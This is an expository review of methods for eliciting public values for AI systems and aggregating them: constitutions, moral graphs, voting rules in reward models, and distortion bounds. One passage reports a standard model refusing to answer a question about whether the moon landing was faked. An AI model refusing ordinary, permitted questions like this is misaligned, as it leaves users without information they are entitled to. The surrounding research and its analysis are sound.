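| More morally grounded | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

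When another 50 participants rated principles from both lists one at a time, the preference disappeared. The inverse method's principles scored slightly higher on every measure, although most of the differences could be due to chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. In other words, people notice what a list leaves out only when they see the whole list. All ten of the inverse method's principles concern clear, polite and detailed answers. A principle such as "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user" is unobjectionable on its own, but a constitution containing only principles like it doesn't address harm.

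This also makes it hard to say how much the written reasons contributed. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution, and the general statements added those subjects. To measure the value of reasons alone, researchers would have to compare constitutions built from the same choices with and without reasons, but Bell and colleagues compared only their complete method with the inverse one. The flurk example shows that a reason can correct a wrong inference, but the survey doesn't show how often that happens.

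The models trained on the two constitutions scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, differing in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on both a test of general knowledge and a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers themselves coded 11% of the grounded model's answers as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's. Most benchmark questions have nothing to do with the principles on which the constitutions differ, so similar scores on them are only weak evidence that the choice of constitution doesn't matter.

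### Letting the public propose and vote

Respondents can also write the principles themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. In total, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

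Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests they thought training couldn't meet. They rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot of the time couldn't do. Many AI agents can now send messages, so a moderator who removed that statement today would be deciding a question the public had raised.

The software then sorted voters into two opinion groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that would agree with it, multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and two statements each have 90% support overall. If 90% of each group supports the first statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the whole larger group but only 70% of the smaller group supports the second, it scores 1 × 0.7 = 0.70. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would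 qualify. The rule protects a minority that the software recognises as a group.

The researchers chose the cut-off to match Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and not by deciding how much support a principle ought to have. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

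Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models were practically equal in language and mathematics, and people comparing them found no clear difference in helpfulness. The standard model had a barely significant lead in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Using the public's principles therefore did no obvious damage to the model's abilities.

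The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers than the standard model's were, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. What people want from an AI can differ from what they think themselves, and a model that does what they want will then score worse on a test that compares its answers with their opinions.

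These measurements don't show whether the model follows its constitution, and the researchers had only examples, not a direct test. In one example, the public model explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the standard model refused to answer. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. Lower bias is consistent with the public's principles, but each constitution contains 95 ideas, so it is hard to tell which were responsible.

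### Values as criteria for choosing

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, doubt that votes on statements reveal values at all. Their examples from the public exercise include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can both vote for the second statement while disagreeing about what the right thing is in every case.

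The researchers borrow a definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treats values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes about friendship. The researchers define a value more exactly as a set of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where the person considers attending to them part of living well.

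Moral Graph Elicitation begins with an interview by GPT-4. Participants choose a difficult message that a chatbot might receive and say what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when the person acted on it. GPT-4 then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit. Three people who all say they value honesty might get different cards. One card might be about the limits of the evidence, another about how a listener could misunderstand, and the third about speaking sincerely. Each card gives a model more guidance than the word "honesty" would.

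Participants next judge which values are wiser. Value A is wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learned to choose by A would no longer need B, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it against something else. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the program draws an arrow from the first value to the second. In one case, participants agreed that helping users put their own understanding into words was wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

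The arrows form the moral graph. The researchers use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the leading values in each context. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then the judgment that A is wiser than B also raises D's score, which would not happen in a count of direct votes.

### Do judgments of wisdom converge?

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking which weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

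Judgments of wisdom could easily have formed cycles, with A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, but the researchers found only one small one. They also left out about 4% of cases because they could not resolve the conflict between the values. They take this as evidence that people largely agree on which values are wiser, even on abortion.

This result calls for caution, partly because there were fairly few chances for a circle to appear. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. GPT-4 also chose pairs in which one value could plausibly improve on the other, and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A participant who answers "yes" may agree with the judgment or may have been persuaded by the story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A simple test would be to write stories in both directions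 for each pair and give each version to half of the participants. If most of one half approve the move from A to B and most of the other half approve the move from B to A, the agreement comes from the stories.

Agreement was also easier because people were asked how a chatbot should talk to a user. The advice on one card for the abortion message was to help the girl find people with more life experience to talk to. Someone who thinks abortion is murder and someone who thinks it is a right could both accept that advice and still disagree about whether she may have the abortion. Their agreement is useful to a chatbot's developer, but it should not be mistaken for agreement about abortion.

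Klingefjord and colleagues hope that wiser values will rise as more people take part. They tracked "Informed Autonomy", the most common value in 60 interviews with participants who had had or considered an abortion. As votes came in, it rose under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one value on one topic, and the result supports the method only if personal experience is a good guide to wisdom on abortion, which some participants might dispute.

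In a survey after the process, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. When the researchers showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% said theirs was in a fair position. Participants also gave higher ratings than two comparable groups who had used Polis.

This endorsement is fairly good evidence that the interviews produced cards people recognised as their own, and that few resented being outranked. But participants had edited their cards until they were satisfied, so their high approval of the cards is unsurprising. They judged only a small part of the graph, and the study didn't train a chatbot on it for them to judge. People can also think a procedure is fair but its result is wrong, as voters do when their side loses an election. The participants' approval therefore doesn't show that the values at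 the top of the graph are wiser.

### When choices and reasons disagree

The methods described so far mostly assume that the reasons people give are the ones they act on. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, examine what to do when a person's reasons and choices suggest different values. They used a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options and could explain each decision. Annotators had marked which values appeared in each explanation, and the researchers ranked five of these values for each participant.

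Suppose someone gives 30 points to letting the municipality take the lead, 40 to letting residents organise things themselves, and 30 to generating energy on a large scale in a few places. The researchers began with a table of which values are relevant to which options, based on everyone's explanations. It links cost-effectiveness to all three options, so cost-effectiveness scores 100. It links self-determination only to the first two, so self-determination scores 70. But this person mentions only self-determination when explaining the 40 points. The program therefore removes the link between cost-effectiveness and that option, which lowers the score for cost-effectiveness to 60 and puts self-determination ahead.

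The table links all six options to cost-effectiveness, so a method that used only the points would rank it first for every participant, however they divided their points. This is another form of the flurk problem, one that adding participants would not fix.

Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined points and explanations matched them 2.64 times as often as a method that used points alone. Explanations alone did nearly as well as the combination, so most of the benefit came from the explanations. However, the evaluators agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons they both made. They also read the same explanations that the better methods used, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

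The second half of the proposal is to ask participants about conflicts between their choices and explanations. Participants can correct the program if it has misread an explanation, or reconsider or further explain a choice if it really does differ from their stated reason. Since not everyone will have time for this, Liscio and colleagues suggest starting with the people whose choices and explanations differ most. In conversations they simulated by looking up the annotators' labels, this order worked no better than a random one. It tended to select people who had written very little, whose explanations differed from their choices mainly because they mentioned few values. A program could probably do better by looking for direct contradictions, but the idea still needs a test with real participants.

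The method gives priority to explanations because it is based on the philosophical view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. Liscio and colleagues note psychologist Jonathan Haidt's rival view that moral choices come more from intuition than from reasoning. If Haidt is right, a written reason may be a justification the person came up with after choosing. It may still be a good guide to policy, since people can be held to reasons they have given in public, but it would be a poor guide to what they will choose next. Designers should therefore decide in advance whether they want to learn which reasons should guide policy or what people will choose.

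### Keeping disagreement in the text

A constitution that contains only the winning principles gives no sign of who objected to them. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest recording the objections. They have national AI models in mind, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, a committee would decide on them, and each provision would carry one of three labels:

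| Label | When it applies | What the constitution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion ends without serious objection | One text |
| Contested | Disagreement survives informed discussion | A main text and one or more minority texts |
| Underdetermined | The right answer depends on where and how people use the model | A deliberate gap, to be filled later |

A disagreement counts as contested only if it concerns values, since evidence could settle a factual dispute, and comes from a recognisable group rather than scattered individuals. Whoever asks for the label must show that both conditions are met. This requirement is meant to stop the committee from using the label to avoid hard decisions. The committee regularly reviews contested provisions and may later make a minority text the main one. It also drafts the minority texts itself, so that the losing side doesn't end up with the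 worse wording.

This scheme preserves information that other methods discard, so anyone can see whether the same group is in the minority in one version after another. But the label doesn't determine what a model should do. The model could present both views, follow the main text by default or pass the case to a person, and Beltoft and colleagues leave that choice to those who train and deploy it. They also recognise that too many contested provisions would make the constitution unclear, and that a committee could collect citizens' contributions and then ignore them.

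Their only test so far is a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. In nearly every run, at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. But developers held half of the committee's seats, and the researchers assumed they were honest. When developers held only a quarter of the seats and at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, the typical constitution was almost entirely harmful. The simulation also gives every provision a true label, harmful or harmless, which committee members try to detect. The real disputes about values that the scheme is meant to address have no such labels.

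### What a written principle leaves open

Principles are easy to read and discuss because they leave out the details of particular cases, but someone has to work out how they apply to each new case a model handles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this to the work of a judge, who must often appeal to considerations such as justice or policy because existing rules and earlier decisions support more than one outcome. Courts publish their reasons, and later judges can follow or reject them. A model trained on a constitution usually leaves no comparable record of which principle it applied or why.

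Vagueness can even help a principle get selected. A rule that favours principles with support from every opinion group also favours wording that each group can interpret in its own way. For example, the principle that a model should be truthful would appeal both to the PRISM participants who wanted expert consensus and to those who wanted every side of a question, but it wouldn't specify which of these the model should give.

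Principles also conflict. A constitution may ask for answers that are as helpful as possible and answers that avoid any risk of harm, but an answer to a question about drug doses can fail to satisfy both. Huang and colleagues included each public principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. Feature weights at least specify how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Moral graphs deal with some conflicts by specifying the context in which one value takes precedence, but a model still has to recognise that context.

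The effect of a constitution can depend heavily on the model that interprets it. In one test, Findeis and colleagues gave the same constitution, which GPT-4o had written from reversed choices, to GPT-4o and an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o agreed with most of those reversed choices, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance. Both models are now long outdated, and current models probably follow unusual instructions more reliably. Even so, a constitution that the public has approved may produce different behaviour each time a developer replaces the model that interprets it.

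More specific principles would leave less to interpretation. According to *C3AI*, earlier research found that a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, but that specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. However, ordinary respondents may lack the knowledge to write specific principles. In the method that *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, 2024) describes for questions about mental health, the public agrees on broad objectives and experts write detailed rules for achieving them. At least 96% of the US public, give or take two points, supported the objectives, and a program that applied the rules rated answers much as human experts did (a correlation of 0.84). The experts interpret the objectives, and other people can inspect the rules they write.

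Designers can also go back to the people who approved the principles, show them prompts on which two readings of a principle lead to different answers, and ask which answer they had in mind. For a principle about truthfulness, the prompt might be a question on which most experts agree but a vocal minority doesn't. If people who voted for the same sentence choose different answers, the designer knows that the vote didn't settle which reading to use and that someone still has to choose one.

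## How should many people's answers be combined?

Even when everyone's preferences are known exactly, the winner can depend on the aggregation rule, which turns many people's answers into one decision, model or text. Suppose 60% of respondents rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, so A wins by majority vote, although 40% of people consider it the worst option and nobody ranks B last. B wins under the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. B gets an average of 1.4 points per person, A 1.2 and C 0.4.

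In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find that conflicting preferences arise at many stages of AI development, from labelling data to setting training objectives. They argue that developers usually weigh these preferences implicitly or not at all.

### Averaging people's weights

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each Moral Machine voter and then averaged the models' weights, partly because a car whose brakes have failed has only a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time to run 1.3 million models. Each voter's scores are linear in the features, so the averaged model gives every outcome the average of all the voters' scores. For example, if one voter's model subtracts four points for each pedestrian killed and another's subtracts two, the average of the two subtracts three.

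The car then picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that a vote under most common rules would pick the same outcome, or at least put it in a tie for first place. This holds for any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Examples include the Borda count and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority.

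The proof treats the public as voters whose scores vary by chance around the averaged model's scores. If outcome a has a higher score than outcome b in the averaged model, then any ranking that puts a above b is at least as common among these voters as the same ranking with a and b swapped. A reasonable voting rule therefore has no basis for ranking b above a.

The averaged model also makes consistent choices when the list of options changes, though real electorates may not. If half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v, the Borda count picks x. Without the losing options u and v, it picks y.

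However, the voting rules give the same result only for the imaginary crowd. For the actual voters in the opening example, the Borda count and Copeland's rule give different results. Averaging does not settle which rule is right, because it replaces the real mix of voters with one for which the choice of rule hardly matters.

To see how much this changes decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual voters' models. The winners matched in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the averaged model nearly always picked the majority's choice. This is reassuring if the majority should win every case, but not if a group that is regularly outvoted should sometimes get its way.

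### How much say does a minority get?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to such a population. They assumed it has two groups, with identical weights within each group. A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with one dimension for each feature. They gave all the arrows the same length, so the two groups' arrows differ only in direction. If cases are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups whose arrows are 60 degrees apart disagree on 60/180, or a third, of them.

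Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. Draw the majority's arrow as (1, 0) and the minority's as (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. The average is:

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.5, 0.87) = (0.85, 0.26)

This arrow points 17 degrees away from the majority's. The averaged model therefore sides with the minority in 17/60, or 28%, of the disputed cases, slightly less than the group's share of the population. The same calculation for other angles gives:

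| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

When the groups' arrows are averaged, they cancel out more the further apart the groups are, and the average points mostly in the majority's direction. The minorities that disagree most therefore have the least influence on the result.

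Whether a 30% minority should win 30% of disputes is a moral question. If the population voted on each case separately, a united majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives the minority more influence than voting would. But averaging does not give everyone an equal share of influence, though a designer might assume it does. The exact percentages are illustrative because people within real groups hold different views, but Feffer and colleagues expect the problem to persist.

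Averaging people's fitted weights without first scaling each person's weight vector to the same length also gives people unequal influence. Erratic answers produce small weights, so people who answer consistently influence the average more. Someone torn between two serious considerations may therefore count for less than someone who follows a simple rule.

### When respondents exaggerate

People who know how a system will combine their answers may not answer truthfully. In the 60-degree example, if the majority is truthful, the minority could report weights pointing 115 degrees away from the majority's. This would pull the average to 25 degrees from the majority's weights and raise the minority's share of disputed cases from 28% to 42%.

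The majority can exaggerate too, and it has more influence on the average. Feffer and colleagues proved that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true weights exactly. A pair of reports is an equilibrium if neither group could do better by changing its own. In this example's equilibrium, the minority reports weights 90 degrees from the majority's true ones, and the majority exaggerates by 25 degrees in the opposite direction. The two exaggerations cancel out, so the majority wins every dispute. For a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists whenever the groups' true weights are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

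Feffer and colleagues argue that the members of a group don't need to coordinate their lies, as long as each knows the size of the groups and the direction of the average. Hospital staff whose survey answers will determine who gets organs might have this knowledge and a reason to lie, whereas a visitor answering 14 questions about car accidents has neither the knowledge nor much reason to lie.

Taking the median of each weight makes exaggeration less effective. If three people give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 3, the third can raise the average from 2 to 11 by reporting 30, but the median stays at 2. Under Feffer and colleagues' assumptions, neither the majority nor the minority could gain by lying about its weights. However, the median can also discount a minority's sincere views, just as it discounts exaggerated ones. Under the same assumptions, the median of each weight would be the majority's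 weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even if everyone were honest.

Random dictatorship treats minorities better. The system draws one respondent at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a respondent's answers matter only if that respondent is drawn. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of prevailing in each draw, so it will win about 30% of disputes over time if the system makes a new draw for each case, but will probably get nothing if the system draws only once and keeps the result.

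The usual objection to random dictatorship is that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. A patient could be denied a donated kidney because of a view that only one respondent in a thousand holds, and two identical cases could end differently. Designers could make the first outcome less likely by excluding options that nearly everyone rejects, but respondents might then have a reason to misreport which options they reject. Drawing a respondent at random seems easier to defend for close calls between patients, where many people would flip a coin anyway, than for a system's basic rules.

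The same conflict between honesty and good results appears in RLHF. In 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single dishonest respondent can badly damage a model trained by existing methods. They also proved that any method that removes all incentive to lie must sometimes achieve only a small fraction of the possible benefit, and this fraction shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Their compromise method uses medians. It leaves people little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as the numbers of respondents and answers increase. That guarantee requires the data to cover the relevant kinds of answer well.

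### A reward model's hidden voting rule

Developers who train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons are holding a vote, perhaps without realizing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering. If every pair of options is compared equally often and the model can give each option any score, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule.

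In the opening example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply the following choices:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model's predictions are all wrong, but they add up to the right total for each option. A's two percentages add up to 120 in both columns, and B's add up to 140 (40 + 100 in reality, 58 + 82 in the model). Maximum likelihood fitting always matches these totals when the scores are unrestricted, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score. A chatbot trained to maximise that score would give answer B, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

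B may well be the better choice, since nobody dislikes it much. But without answer C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's average to 0.8 points and leave A in front with 1.2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes these as inherited weaknesses, because every method of training on preferences contains some collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one.

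Changing the rule cannot remove every weakness. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that produces a complete and consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, ranks A above B whenever everyone does, and ranks A against B only by how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only such rule follows one fixed person's preferences and ignores everyone else's. The Borda count does not meet the last requirement, which is why C can affect how A ranks against B.

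Counting wins also loses information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by one point for each of the wealthy 80% and raises it by twenty points for each of the other 20%. Mentioning them raises the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

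Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the option with the highest average benefit from people's comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted ranking is correct if hidden differences between people affect every option in the same random way, but some topics, such as Pell Grants, matter far more to some users than to others. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be a safeguard, since a small group may very strongly want something dangerous.

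Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to respondents. In one dataset from 2022, respondents judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this dataset, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data.

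They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Wide ranges indicated disagreement. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the 25% to 13%, and the model remained almost as accurate about helpfulness. These language models are outdated, but the method is still useful for finding disagreements that nobody recorded.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

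A reward model usually has even less freedom than the Borda theorem assumes, because it must calculate scores from an answer's features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call the resulting problem linear social choice. Each person ranks the options by a weighted sum of features, and the collective ranking must also come from a weighted sum. They tested rules for this problem against two standards:

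- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some weighted sum would rank every pair of options as the majority does, the rule produces that ranking.

Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model violates both, as does every similar method that adds up convex penalties for disagreeing with people's choices. In this version of Ge and colleagues' counterexample, with invented features and numbers, chatbot answers differ in detail and warmth. Of the respondents, 60% give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4. The other 40% give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0.

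| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A, slightly shorter | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B, slightly shorter | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C, revised | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Everyone prefers the revised version of C. The majority likes the added warmth more than it misses the detail, and the minority prefers less detail. But if everyone compares every pair without error, the best-fitting weights are about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for warmth. With these weights, the revision changes C's score by −0.1 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.09, or about −0.018, so it ranks below the original.

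The model ranks the two versions of C against everyone's preference because they are almost the same. Getting that pair wrong adds little to the total penalty, so the weights depend mostly on the pairs that differ a lot, on which people disagree. The mistake does little harm in this example, but a system optimised to increase the model's score would keep removing such detail-for-warmth trades, even though every respondent wants them.

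Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both standards. It builds on Copeland's rule by considering only the options that some set of weights could put first, and giving first place to the one that beats the most rivals. It fills the remaining places in the same way, and never reverses a unanimous preference. Their work is theoretical, and they did not try to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm. It learns linear rewards that violate the two standards less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model does, and it can handle real data in which people have compared only some of the pairs.

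A rule can pass these tests, respecting every unanimous preference and every consistent majority, and still leave Pell Grants out of the chatbot's advice.

### How much benefit can comparisons miss?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case for that method. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they could have had.

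The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by a Bradley-Terry model in which a number β sets how reliably they pick the option they prefer. If β = 5, someone who gives one option a utility of 1 and another 0 will pick the better one 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, that falls to 62%.

Now suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option, while the remaining 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. When A is compared with another option, nearly all of the minority choose A. So do 38% of the majority, because their preference for the other option is too weak for them to choose it consistently. The overall split is almost exactly 50–50, as it is for every other pair. The comparisons therefore don't reveal that A has a higher average utility, 0.20 compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

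From examples like this one, Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. Collecting more comparisons from new people does not help.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for an answer, or a random mix of answers, that no other would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the opening example it would choose A. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. If training can change the chatbot freely, RLHF's distortion for β = 5 is above 2.5 but at most 6.4, the square of the limit.

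In practice, developers keep a chatbot close to its starting model, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose most people love answer C, get a little from A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. If C appears in most comparisons, B can earn a higher score than A by beating C slightly more often. This does no harm if the chatbot can give answer C, but if the starting model hardly ever produces C, training will favor B over A, even though almost nobody wants B.

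Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the available answers directly. Its guarantee is a good reason to prefer it where respondents differ a lot, but these results describe worst cases, and nobody has shown how often real users come close to them. The finding also applies to chatbot rankings. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to its users' votes, so the top-ranked chatbot may not be the one that benefits users most on average.

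### Asking each person twice

A small change in how researchers collect answers can reveal much more about disagreement. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a learner can find out when each person answers only one or two questions, but the learner can choose the questions freely and ask as many people as it needs.

One comparison per person is enough to learn the population's average weights, and therefore which answer has the highest average utility, but not to learn how far people differ. For example, one town might be divided evenly over religion and another over politics. If researchers ask each resident to choose between a religious answer with a slight left-wing slant and a secular one with a slight right-wing slant, both towns split 50–50, the first over religion and the second over politics.

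Next, the researchers swap the slants and ask the same people again. Both towns split 50–50 again, but in the first town, everyone who chose the religious answer before chooses it again, whereas in the second, everyone who chose it before now rejects it. The researchers can therefore tell the towns apart from each person's pair of answers, but not from the totals. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough, given enough people, to recover the whole distribution of weights. One question per person also works if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers an answer.

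Designers can use this information to avoid answers that please some people at the expense of others. One measure in the paper subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. Suppose answer X averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 4, while Y averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the multiple is one half, X scores 3 and Y scores 4, so the designer would choose Y.

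These results are consistent with those on distortion because they assume away the hardest part of the problem. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same length, so nobody cares more than anybody else overall. In Gölz and colleagues' example, by contrast, the minority gets ten times as much from its favourite as the majority does. Ge and colleagues also assume that the learner can produce a pair of answers that differ in any direction it chooses. Without that freedom, even complete rankings cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best average utility, according to an earlier result that they cite.

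Ge and colleagues note that developers typically discard the record of which answers came from the same person. Developers could easily keep this record by giving each respondent an anonymous number.

### Representing groups with several answers

Sometimes a system does not need a single winner. A chatbot could offer several replies, and a report on public opinion can include several positions. Ge and colleagues also score sets of answers, by how much each person likes their favourite in the set. In the opening example, offering both A and B would give everyone their first choice.

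In 2023, Fish and colleagues applied a similar idea to written opinions in a method they call generative social choice. Ordinary voting rules need a list of options, but there is no complete list of everything people might want to say. Their method uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. A discriminative query asks how strongly a particular person would agree with a particular statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

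Suppose 100 people have described their views and the organisers want five statements, so each should represent 20 people. The model first writes a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The 20 people who rate it highest are assigned to it and leave the pool. The model repeats this with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation, which means that no group of 20 people would all rate another statement 4 out of 5 or higher while each rates their assigned statement below 4. The same holds for any other threshold. A fifth of the population with a shared view is therefore guaranteed representation, even if everyone else rejects that view. A constitution that includes only principles supported by every opinion group would leave that view out.

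Fish and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 100 US residents, and a large majority felt the five statements represented them well. The mathematical guarantee is weaker in practice, because a language model has to predict how people would rate statements they have never seen. If it predicts badly for people with unusual views, the method will assign them statements that don't fit, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake. People therefore need to rate the final statements themselves as a check.

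When a kidney can go to only one patient, a set of statements describing people's disagreement doesn't determine who should get it. Designers can still check how much the outcome depends on the aggregation rule by applying an average, a majority vote and a Borda count to the same answers and listing the cases in which the winners differ. If there are few such cases, the choice of rule matters little for most patients. If there are many, or if the same group loses each time under the chosen rule, the designers face a decision that the respondents' answers don't settle.

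## Are elicited preferences a legitimate basis for a system's decisions?

Measuring people's preferences accurately does not settle whether a system should act on them. Suppose a hospital measured public opinion about kidney patients without error and found that most people would pass over heavy drinkers, as Freedman and colleagues' respondents usually did. The hospital would still have to decide whether to follow that opinion. An election binds a government, even though ballots record preferences crudely, because voters have a recognised right to decide. People who answer a market survey have no such right, so the results are not binding, however accurate they are.

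Most experiments on elicitation test accuracy, usually by measuring how well the learner predicts answers left out of its training data. Critics doubt that the answers should have authority over a system's decisions. They object to how little say respondents get, to the options respondents are given, and to using preferences as a system's goal at all.

### Ten ways to judge participation

Michael Feffer, who led the study of how averaging treats minorities, also worked on a broader survey of the field. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, compared several existing methods and proposed ten axes for judging how far people without technical training take part in building a system. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, applied the axes to public surveys about AI, using 44 published papers and their own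 pilot survey of 282 people in six countries:

| Axis | How surveys about AI usually do |
|---|---|
| Representation | Claims of a representative sample can mislead |
| Stage | Researchers mostly ask early, to inform design or policy |
| Setting | Online, often with unclear pay |
| Resources | Papers report recruitment and budgets inconsistently |
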